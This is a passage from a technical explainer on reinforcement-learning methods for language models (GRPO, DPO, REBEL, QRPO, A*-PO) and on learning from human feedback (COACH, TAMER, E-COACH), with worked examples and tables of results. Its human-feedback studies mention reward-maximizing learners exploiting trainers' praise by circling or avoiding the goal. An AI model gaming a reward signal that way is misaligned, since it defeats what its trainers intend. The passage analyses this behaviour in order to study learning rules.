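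If one response in a group of four is right (reward 1) and the rest are wrong (reward 0), GRPO's baseline is the mean reward, 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Under RLOO the advantages are 4/3 as large, 1 and −0.33, so the choice of baseline changes only the size of the step. GRPO also divides its advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient.

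PPO and GRPO usually take several steps on each batch of responses. After the first step the responses come from a slightly older policy, π_old, so the program weights each token by the ratio ρ = π/π_old and maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

Here A is the advantage, and clipping limits ρ to a range around 1. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that clipping restrains the policy only weakly. The first step on each batch starts at ρ = 1, where clipping has no effect, so one large step can move the policy far from where it started, and clipping then removes the gradient without moving the policy back.

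### Cancelling Z with pairs

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it disappears when a method compares two responses to the same prompt. Let s(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the log-ratio multiplied by β. For the best policy, the formula above gives

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = s(y₁) − s(y₂).

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, give its loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r as

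L = −log σ(s(y_c) − s(y_r)).

DPO uses the usual loss for a reward model, with s in place of the score, so developers can train the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO also fits the evidence reading, since it treats each choice as a noisy observation of an underlying reward.

REBEL, introduced by Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, needs a numerical reward for each response, and regresses the difference:

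L = [(s(y₁) − s(y₂)) − (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))]².

REBEL normally works in rounds. In each round the latest policy writes new responses and also becomes the reference policy for s.

In the example, a right answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one. REBEL stops when the gap in s reaches 1. DPO uses only which answer won, and at that gap it still pushes the two apart with about half its initial strength (σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, compared with σ(0) = 0.5). DPO would have a finite target only if judges disagreed.

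Neither loss fixes the level of s. Values of 0.59 and −0.41 satisfy REBEL, but so do −1 and −2, which make both answers less likely. The second solution would be impossible if these were the only two possible answers, because their probabilities would have to add up to 1. But a language model can move the missing probability to responses that are not in the data, which can cause likelihood displacement.

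### Making Z computable with quantiles

A method that could compute Z would not need pairs. Matrenok and colleagues observe that Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it depends only on the rewards those responses earn. Estimating that average can still take far too many samples, because a few rare, high rewards dominate it. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

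Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with its quantile, R_q: the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90 percent of them has a quantile of 0.9. If the rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The average is then a simple integral:

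Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss needs only one scored response at a time:

L = [R_q(x,y) − β log Z_q − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]².

At β = 0.1, β log Z_q is about 0.77. A response at the 0.9 quantile therefore has a target of 0.13, which is a log-ratio of 1.3 after dividing by β, so its probability should rise to 3.7 times its reference value. A response at the 0.5 quantile should fall to about 7 percent of its reference value, even though it is as good as the reference policy's typical answer.

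Quantiles discard the size of the original reward, so a tiny improvement counts as a large one if many reference responses have almost the same score. Quantiles also become less informative once the model outperforms nearly all of the reference policy's responses, although developers can then update the reference policy.

### QRPO compared with other fitting methods

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but uses the response's log-probability divided by its length in place of the log-ratio. The researchers trained 225 models with each method. In a test on LeetCode programming problems, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed:

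| Training | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT) | 20.9 |
| SimPO | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 26.1 |
| DPO | 30.2 |
| QRPO | 32.7 |

The researchers attribute QRPO's lead to its use of absolute rewards, which the other methods lose when they convert rewards to preferences. That explains only some of the results in the table, because DPO did better than REBEL even though it uses only the sign of the difference between two rewards and REBEL also uses the size.

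The researchers tested general chat with AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses over those in a standard set. With the Llama model, QRPO's length-corrected win rates were 50.6 and 49.8 percent on two training datasets, compared with 49.2 and 47.0 for SimPO, the best alternative. QRPO had almost no lead with a Mistral model, scoring 44.4 to SimPO's 44.0 on one dataset and tying with SimPO and DPO at 38.8 on the other.

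These chat results are also weaker evidence for absolute scores than they seem. On the first dataset, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference response. Such an estimate can only be 0 or 1, so it shows only whether the training response scored at least as high as one other response. QRPO could still use that result as a fixed target for one response, which DPO cannot do.

All the methods in the study fit a policy to existing responses. Matrenok and colleagues did not compare QRPO with GRPO, and they list a comparison with policy-improvement methods as an open question.

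### Where the two families meet

The two families look quite different, but their updates are closely related. Training on the squared loss moves the parameters in the direction

−∇L = 2β [r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] ∇log π(y|x).

This is a policy-gradient step weighted by the term in brackets. At the start of training, the model is the reference policy, so the log-ratio is 0 and the weight is r − β log Z. If the model itself generated the responses, this is an ordinary policy-gradient step with β log Z as the baseline.

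In the example the weights are 0.59 for a right answer and −0.41 for a wrong one. GRPO's baseline for a large group would be 0.2, giving weights of 0.8 and −0.2. With a softmax policy over the two answers, the average push on the preference for the right answer is 0.16 in both cases:

- Regression: 0.2 × 0.59 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.41 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16
- Gradient: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16

The relationship still holds after the first step if the model keeps writing new responses. Matrenok and colleagues show that the weight is then the reward minus the KL penalty and a baseline. The average step is therefore the same as a policy-gradient step on the penalized objective. This requires holding the sampled responses fixed when computing the gradient, as fitting methods normally do.

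The difference becomes clear when a program reuses an old response. Suppose it stored a right answer when the model was right 20 percent of the time, and replays it later:

| Current probability of a right answer | Weight under regression | Weight under a stored advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.59 | +0.80 |
| 0.50 | +0.13 | +0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | +0.80 |

Regression stops at the best policy and pulls the model back if it overshoots, whereas the stored advantage keeps pushing the model past it. GRPO's clipping would stop this at a probability of 0.24 because that is 20 percent above the starting probability, regardless of where the best policy is.

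In the last row, a right answer with full reward becomes less likely, much as the robot in the first example stopped staying after a reward. Here the reversal is what the developer asked for, because the model has moved further than the penalty justifies. The reversal would be a mistake if Z or β were wrong.

The stopping point comes from the KL penalty as well as the squared error. A gradient method that includes that penalty in its reward also has an average step of 0 at the best policy. With regression, the weight at that policy is 0 for every response, not just on average, so the training data can come from an older model, another model or a person.

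### Solving the regression completely

A single gradient step on the squared loss does not solve the regression. Gao and colleagues examine the exact solution to a simplified version, in which a straight-line approximation replaces the log-ratio. Finding the parameters that minimize the squared error in this version is one step of the Gauss–Newton method. They prove that it is also a natural policy gradient step, which is an ordinary policy gradient step rescaled so that its length reflects how much the model's probabilities change instead of how much its parameters change.

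In the two-answer example, suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of a right answer, which starts at about −1.39. The ordinary gradient is 0.16, so a step size of 2 raises the log-odds by 0.32 and the chance of a right answer from 20 to about 26 percent. The natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the parameter and is also 0.16 here. The result is 1, so the same step size raises the log-odds by 2 and the chance of a right answer to the target of 65 percent.

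Gao and colleagues also show that, with a finite number of pairs, each response's reward acts as a baseline for the other response in the pair, much as in RLOO. In practice, they train with AdamW, a standard optimizer that takes many small gradient steps, because the matrix Gauss–Newton needs is too large for a language model. The proof therefore describes an idealized version of REBEL.

Their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts compared REBEL with an iterative version of DPO. Both methods generated new pairs of summaries during training and scored them with the same reward model, but REBEL used the size of the reward difference, while DPO used only which summary scored higher. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human ones 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for PPO, 63.1 percent for iterative DPO and 53.7 percent for ordinary DPO,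 which trained on a fixed set of human preferences. Using the size of the reward difference seems to have helped here, unlike on LeetCode, and fresh data probably helped at least as much.

The comparison with gradient methods is closer. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL had a win rate of 78.1 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for RLOO with four responses per prompt and 77.6 percent for PPO. The standard deviation of REBEL's result was 1.7 points, and the RLOO and PPO figures came from other papers, so these results do not show which method is better. REBEL needed less time and memory than RLOO or PPO.

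### Regression on the optimal advantage

For rewards of 0 and 1, estimating Z is much easier than the figure of 10⁴⁰ samples suggests. If the reference policy is right with probability p, then Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β), and a modest number of samples gives a fair estimate of p as long as it isn't close to 0. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use this in a method called A\*-PO:

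1. Before training, the reference policy writes eight responses to each prompt. The program averages exp(r/β) over them and takes β times the logarithm of the result as its estimate of the optimal value, V\*(x) = β log Z(x).
2. During training, the current model writes one response to each prompt, and the program minimizes [β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − V\*(x))]².

The optimal value depends only on the reference policy, so the program can compute it once. GRPO's baseline is the current policy's average reward, which changes throughout training, so the program needs several new responses each time to estimate it.

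In practice, however, Brantley and colleagues use two values of β: 0.5 for estimating V\* and 0.001 in the loss. In the two-answer example, the target for a right answer is then a log-ratio of 0.59 / 0.001, or about 590. Right answers start with a total probability of 20 percent, so together they can become at most five times as likely, a log-ratio of 1.6. At that limit, the log-ratio term would reduce the weight only from 0.588 to about 0.587. The regression therefore never gets near its target, and with fresh responses the method works much like a policy gradient with a fixed baseline.

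Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on competition math problems. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, gave these results on MATH500, a set of test problems:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |

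A\*-PO was the fastest at every model size, but it was the most accurate only with the largest model. GRPO was ahead by 0.2 points with the smallest model, and REBEL by 0.8 points with the middle one. GRPO also used only two responses per prompt, so it learned nothing from a prompt when both were right or both were wrong.

Xu and Ding object that A\*-PO's value estimate stays fixed while the policy improves. A fixed estimate is correct for a regression target, since the best policy does not depend on the current one. The objection is stronger if the estimate actually serves as a baseline. Their own method, SPO, also uses one response per prompt, but it keeps a running prediction of each prompt's reward. It updates this prediction with the basic target rule, taking larger steps when the policy has changed a lot, and uses it as the baseline for a clipped policy-gradient step. On five hard math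 benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, SPO beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points when each model took a majority vote over 32 answers. A method can therefore outperform GRPO without using groups of responses while still treating the reward as a direction.

### Training on responses from an older model

Regression should have its clearest advantage on old data, and large training systems produce a lot of it. Developers often generate responses with a separate program, the inference engine, while the main program trains the model. The engine may run an older copy of the model, and even an up-to-date copy can give slightly different probabilities. GRPO corrects for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Ritter and colleagues note that these ratios make learning noisier and become unreliable when the policies differ greatly.

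Their method, OAPL, uses the same squared loss as A\*-PO, but takes the engine's policy as the reference and estimates V\* from the engine's own responses. It outperformed GRPO with importance sampling on three competition math benchmarks, even though OAPL updated the engine only every 50 training steps, while GRPO trained on responses that were at most one step old.

In a coding test, OAPL matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 training responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Some of OAPL's responses came from a policy about 400 updates old. However, Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6 percent and compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured. They also reported the result for the best of four saved versions of their own model.

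These are good results for learning from old responses, but they don't show that squared error caused them. OAPL penalizes departures from the engine's policy, while the GRPO baseline in the math test was restrained only by clipping. Correcting for old data may not always be necessary. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a gradient method that weights log-probabilities by the advantage and leaves out the ratios. Its gradients had a lower error than GRPO's only when the policy had drifted far from the one that generated the responses.

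### When the baseline becomes part of the target

Some regression methods don't estimate Z. The training objectives for Kimi K1.5 and K2 replace β log Z with the average reward. This substitution would not change a policy-gradient step on average, but it does change the target of a regression.

In the two-answer example, the average reward is 0.2 instead of 0.41. The new target probabilities are 0.99 for a right answer and 0.54 for a wrong one, which add up to more than 1, so no policy can match both. The best compromise gives a right answer about 53 percent of the time instead of 65. The two versions of the regression start in the same average direction but end at different policies.

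Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that this compromise is the exact solution to a different objective, with an extra penalty on large changes in probability. The penalty is strongest when the average reward is low, as it often is early in training, and it makes the method less sensitive to errors from small samples. In their math reasoning experiments, the method performed better than standard GRPO and was more stable. An inexact target can therefore work well, partly because it discourages large changes to the policy.

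### Moving the reference policy

A policy gradient step can also make the best response less likely, even when the gradient is exact. Suppose a model has three possible responses: the best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10 percent, a good one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 70 percent, and a worthless one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 20 percent. For a softmax policy, the average gradient changes each response's logit by its probability times its advantage. The good response's logit rises by 0.119 because that response is already common, while the best response's logit rises by only 0.027. After one step of size 1, the average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the probability of the best response falls from 10 to 9.7 percent.

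Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They prove that it can make the basic policy gradient take exponentially many steps to get close to the best possible reward, even if the starting model finds the best response about once in six attempts. A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent the collapse, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare.

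The closed-form solution avoids this problem because it multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so the response with the highest reward always gains. With β = 0.5, the best response in the example rises from 10 to about 14 percent. A developer can then make the new policy the reference and repeat the process with the same strong penalty. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds at β produce the same policy as one round at β/N, so taking small steps does not limit how far the policy can eventually move from the original reference.

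Squared error is only one way to take such steps. Huang and colleagues prove that squared-loss methods, including REBEL and the Kimi method, avoid the collapse, and so do simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty towards a reference that the program regularly updates. The proofs cover models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features, so they may not carry over fully to a large language model. They still suggest that a fairer test of OAPL, which already updates its reference in this way, would compare it with a version of GRPO that has the same kind of penalty.

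## What people's feedback measures, and what happens when a rule assumes wrongly

COACH's convergence argument holds if people's scores follow the advantage on average, while regression on a fixed target works best if an action's score stays the same over time. Researchers have checked these assumptions by asking people to score learners with scripted behaviour. They have also used programs as trainers to see how each learning rule responds to feedback it was not designed for.

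### The same step after different histories

In the virtual-dog experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people online to train a dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each person that the dog started out "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

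Each person watched three walks and scored every step from −50 to 50. In the first two walks the dog behaved as its label suggested. In the third, every dog took the "alright" detour, whatever scores it had received. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that third walk, which was identical for everyone. The last two columns of the table give the scores that two simple models of the trainer would predict, assuming that the dog completes the detour:

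| Dog's first two walks | Mean score | Median score | Advantage over the dog's usual behaviour | Comparison with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | positive | negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero | negative |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative | negative |

The first group's scores differed significantly from those of each of the other two groups. The sign of a score therefore depends on the learner's history, and no single value for this step could fit all three groups.

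The evidence that people praised the improvement is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed. The mean of 9.8 is only just significantly above zero in a one-sided test. It is also well below the median, which suggests that some people strongly criticized a step that most people praised.

The advantage explains the first row but not the other two. An alright dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is 0, yet it received the lowest mean score. The good dog had become worse, so by its advantage it should have received the harshest criticism, but the last two groups did not differ reliably. The regret model of Knox and colleagues, which compares an action with the best possible one, fits those two groups but not the first. Perhaps people compared the dog with the best route unless it had recently done something worse.

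People with an alright dog had already scored the same detour twice, and the dog had followed its script and ignored them, so some of the −18.3 may reflect frustration. Each dog's label also matched its history, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing bad behaviour from that of being told the dog was bad. The result comes from one step in one small grid, so it is good evidence against a fixed score but only rough support for the advantage.

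### Scores as comments on an action

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked what people expect a learner to do with praise. A reward-maximizing learner tries to collect as much praise as possible over time. A learner that treats praise as communication, and so follows the evidence reading, takes it as a sign that its last action was correct and infers which behaviour the trainer has in mind.

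The researchers asked 39 people to teach dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person scored 24 different dogs, each taking a single step, which together covered every possible step on a map of nine tiles. The scale ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed the same data and added further experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

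In the later analysis, 15 people praised correct steps and criticized incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 praised nearly any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. Misunderstanding does not explain most of these cases, because 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when they described the dog's task. The remaining eight people fell into smaller groups. Of all 39 people, 36 gave scores that a reward-maximizing dog could exploit by walking in circles.

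The second pattern is a problem for all three readings. If a trainer equally praises steps towards and away from the house, TAMER predicts the same score for both, the direction rule strengthens both, and Advise counts both as right. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later. If so, their scores made sense for that lesson, but the learner had no way to tell which lesson they were teaching.

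The scores were also less precise than the slider allowed, with 79 percent of answers almost exactly on one of the five labelled points. People did not add the scores as a program would, either. The instructions described the scale as balanced, so two scoldings and two praises should cancel out. But 25 of the 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback, and only seven thought it would not care.

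### Praise that fades

A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage should praise a correct step less as the learner adopts it, and eventually stop. Ho and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which people trained a single dog over several "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule, but the people believed it was responding to them.

In the first experiment, 37 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly on days 6 and 7. On a scale from −1 to 1, their praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.03 a day, and the estimate for day 8 was still 0.65. In the second experiment, 41 people watched a dog that was perfect from day 5 to day 11. Their praise fell by about 0.05 a day, to 0.43 on day 12. At that rate, it would have reached zero about nine days later.

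These scores lie between what the two models predict. A fixed score would not have fallen, while the advantage would have been 0 as soon as the dog always took the right step. The leftover praise does little harm under the basic direction rule, because it strengthens a step that is already correct. Regression does worse, because its prediction for the step falls along with the praise.

Trainers who follow the advantage also need to know how the learner currently behaves, and people were good at judging this. Their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability in the first experiment and 0.93 in the second. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49, although the 2015 paper had reported 0.85 for the first experiment. COACH depends mainly on judgements of current ability. However, a dog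 that gets steadily better is probably easier to judge than a real learner, which may improve in one place and get worse in another.

### Fading or fatigue

People also give feedback less often over time when they train real learning programs. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes people training TAMER agents under four conditions. In all four, they gave feedback much less often later in training than at first.

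MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainers may simply have been tired. This is a problem for a learner that counts silence as approval, because a tired trainer's silence is not evidence about the behaviour.

Fatigue is a poor explanation of the virtual-dog result, since it would not turn criticism into praise and everyone had watched the same number of walks. It also doesn't explain why feedback to the TAMER agents increased at first, although people may have needed time to get used to the controls. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people had to score every step, so they could not save effort by staying silent, though a tired person could still have moved the slider less.

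One way to separate the explanations is to let a well-trained dog get worse. A tired trainer would keep giving mild scores, while one who was following the dog's behaviour would react strongly. The dog in the longer experiment did get worse on day 13, but the published analysis of praise covers only days 2 to 12, so fatigue may still explain some of the decline in praise.

### Changing the labels, the learner or the question

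If people's scores depended heavily on the interface, a designer could choose a learning rule and then build an interface to suit it. But changing the scale's labels seems to make little difference. Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale labelled only with physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a scale labelled only with words, from harsh scolding to strong praise. The groups' average scores did not differ detectably, although a study of this size could miss a small difference.

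People also kept scoring in much the same way when their scoring wasn't working. In three further experiments with 180 people each, participants trained programs that learned from their scores over ten game days. Some programs tried to maximize reward, and others treated scores as signs of the behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught the second group the whole task. They taught the reward-maximizing programs to stay on the path but generally could not get them to finish by entering the house.

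All the programs could learn the task from a simulated trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished the dog for walking backwards or entering the garden. But people did not reduce their praise for steps along the path when the learner was exploiting that praise. In one experiment they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

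People also seem to expect others to treat punishment as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

Scoring habits may still be changeable despite these results, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shifted people's preferences between clips. Similar evidence for live scores is scarce. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell that their feedback improved a policy. A trainer who cannot tell will find it hard to reward improvement, whatever the instructions. The drift that *Pref-GUIDE* found in live ratings suggests that people's standards also change in games more complex than a nine-tile map.

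### Three learners and three kinds of trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues tested what happens when a rule assumes the wrong kind of feedback. In a grid 8 squares wide and 5 high, the agent had to get from one corner to the other corner on the same side, and the six squares directly between them were penalty squares. They compared TAMER (with some random exploration) and COACH (with no memory of earlier actions, λ = 0) against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats each score as a reward and learns the discounted total that follows an action.

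A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a penalty square and 0 otherwise. Action feedback added +1 for every step that matched a best route. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each step under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times and stopped any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

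| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned well | could fail | did poorly |
| Action | did poorly | did best | did well, slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement | struggled for most of training | very poor at first, but the median run was close to COACH after about 10 episodes | did best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH struggled with task feedback because it had no memory of earlier steps, so the reward for reaching the goal affected only the last step. Given memory (λ = 0.9), it learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. Q-learning failed with action feedback because it could collect more praise by avoiding the goal.

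The median doesn't show the most serious result for improvement feedback, which is that in 29 percent of TAMER's runs the agent never improved and ran out of time in all 100 episodes. Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 episodes in 14 percent of its runs. The paper's formula for TAMER raises a problem, so these failures may be weaker evidence than they seem against treating a changing score as a target.

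### A TAMER update with no prediction in it

The standard TAMER update changes the prediction H by α(f − H), where f is the person's score. For the grid experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues print the change as αf, without subtracting H. That rule adds up the scores instead of learning to predict them.

The difference matters most when praise fades. Suppose a trainer gives an action scores of 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0 as the agent adopts it. With α = 0.2, as in the experiment, the two rules produce these values:

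| Score | Printed rule: H + αf | Standard rule: H + α(f − H) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.84 |

Under the standard rule, the action loses value once the praise is smaller than the prediction. If the program skipped scores of 0, as Knox and Stone's version does, the value would stay at 1.32. Under the printed rule, positive scores always raise the value, negative scores always lower it, and zeros leave it unchanged, which is how feedback works when it is read as a direction.

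The printed rule also could not have produced the reversal on the physical robot, which the researchers attribute to a small reward lowering the prediction. So either the grid experiment used a different rule from the robot, or the formula contains a misprint. If the formula is right, the grid experiment compared two ways of accumulating scores, and the 29 percent figure is almost no evidence about regression.

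The failures could instead come from the way the agent chose its actions. Suppose its usual route loops without reaching the goal. If the program calculated advantages from the highest-rated actions alone, most actions in that area would have a value of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the feedback would change nothing. COACH always gives every action some probability, so it has some chance of reaching the goal and receives advantages that are not exactly 0. This is only a possible explanation, but it would fit runs that made no progress at all.

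### E-COACH's objection to COACH

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) assume that nobody knows in advance how a trainer will score. They want one rule that works with three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward of an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage.

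One argument against COACH is that it ignores the discount factor. In a counterexample, an agent starts in the middle of five states. Going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. The discounted total is 4 + 10γ for left and 10 for right, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth only 9, so the agent should go right. COACH adds up the rewards without discounting, compares 14 with 10, and goes left.

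This objection applies fully only if COACH's trace never fades (λ = 1). With λ = 0.5, the trace of the first step halves before the second reward arrives, so COACH credits going left with 4 + 5 = 9 and chooses correctly. Shah and colleagues reply that λ cannot do everything that γ does, because COACH still gives a late step as much weight as an early one. This weighting matters when states share parameters and improving the policy in one state can make it worse in another. In a small grid where each state has its own parameters, the best policy is the same under either weighting. They also accept that COACH should converge if the trainer reports advantages, which is the case it was designed for.

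Their own version, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), keeps a trace that does not fade during an episode and discounts the feedback instead:

e ← e + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γ^t f e

Here t is the number of steps since the episode began, and e returns to 0 at the start of each new episode.

### Why the rule converges with rewards and advantages

With reward feedback, the proof comes from regrouping the updates:

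1. The trace contains every action so far, so each new score affects all the earlier actions in the episode.
2. Collecting the terms for the action at step t gives γ^t ∇log π(a|s) multiplied by f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …, where f₀ is the score for that action and the others are the scores that follow it.
3. If the scores are rewards, that sum is on average the action value Q(s,a).
4. The average update is therefore the policy gradient, as in REINFORCE.

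With advantage feedback, the later terms average to 0, because the advantages in any state average to 0 under the agent's own policy. That leaves, on average, only the advantage of the action itself, which differs from the action value by V(s), and V(s) cancels out as a baseline. Carrying advantages back over a whole episode therefore adds noise but no bias.

These convergence results don't guarantee that the policy becomes optimal. It can settle at a local optimum, or at a saddle point, where the gradient is 0 although better policies are nearby. The derivation also treats the policy as constant during an episode, whereas the algorithm changes it after every step. This difference should be minor if the step size is small.

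### Why policy feedback needs an episode that does not end

For the 1-or-0 feedback, Shah and colleagues treat the scores as rewards in a new task. An agent that always follows the target policy collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

An agent that departs from the target loses at least one of these terms, so the target policy is the best one for collecting scores. The paper also proves that a policy close to the target does well on the original task. This step assumes that E-COACH has already come close to the target policy, which the local guarantee does not ensure.

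The argument also depends on the sum continuing forever. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is one step from a goal. If it keeps receiving 1 for correct behaviour after it arrives, going to the goal is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Stepping away and back forever earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so the agent does best by going to the goal.

If the episode ends at the goal, going there is worth only 1. Stepping back and forth is then worth more, even though every second step is wrong. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the target policy collects every term of an infinite sum, but the sum stops when the policy reaches the goal.

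Changing the scores to 0 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one would remove the problem. Following the target would then always be worth 0, stepping back and forth would be worth about −5.3, and the agent would lose nothing by ending the episode early. Subtracting 1 from every score makes no difference on average to the basic direction rule, but it matters to E-COACH, which adds up scores over the rest of the episode, so a constant in every score counts for more the longer the agent makes the episode last.

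### What the simulations add about TAMER

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER in a 10-by-10 grid with three kinds of feedback: immediate rewards, policy feedback and advantages. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback ten times, with 150 episodes per run. E-COACH and Q-learning performed well with all three kinds. TAMER did well with policy feedback, had some difficulty with advantages, and did badly with immediate rewards, as one would expect of a learner that looks only one step ahead.

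They are less pessimistic about TAMER than one might expect from the 29 percent figure. The best action in any state always has the highest advantage, so an agent whose predictions keep up with the changing scores will choose correctly. But keeping up is hard with any trainer whose standards rise.

The printed TAMER update does subtract the prediction, so this tests regression more directly than the earlier test did. But the results average ten runs in one grid, so they can show only that changing scores make learning harder for TAMER, not how often it fails completely.

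Q-learning's success with policy feedback seems to contradict its failure with action feedback in the earlier experiment. The discount factor, or what happened after the agent reached the goal, may explain the difference. In the example above, finishing is the better choice if γ is below about 0.62, even when the episode ends at the goal.

Many of the people studied by Ho and colleagues praised each correct step of a task that ended at the house. This is close to policy feedback in an episode that ends, a case E-COACH's proof does not cover. E-COACH's long trace is most useful with immediate rewards, which Shah and colleagues note people do not usually give. COACH with a short trace looks safer for such trainers, because later praise then has little effect on the step that made it possible.

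## When approval makes the approved behaviour less likely

Accidental unlearning has two main causes. One is a shortfall, where a score is positive but lower than the learner predicted, so the learner lowers its estimate. The other is spillover, where training that makes one response less likely also makes similar responses less likely, including ones that people preferred. Shortfalls come from how the learner interprets a score, but spillover can occur under any interpretation because it comes from how the learner generalizes.

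### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. At each step the robot moved forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The trainer used a game controller to give scores of +1, +4 or −1, and scores given in quick succession added up. Both learners received the same image features, which described the position and rough distance of a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

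The trainer taught three behaviours directly:

- **Push–pull:** drive to the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** drive to the ball.

The other two behaviours combined simpler ones:

- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught the robot to drive to the ball and turn away once it was close, did the same with the cylinder, and then put both in view.
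- **Cylinder navigation:** drive to the cylinder. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave +4 for the whole approach.

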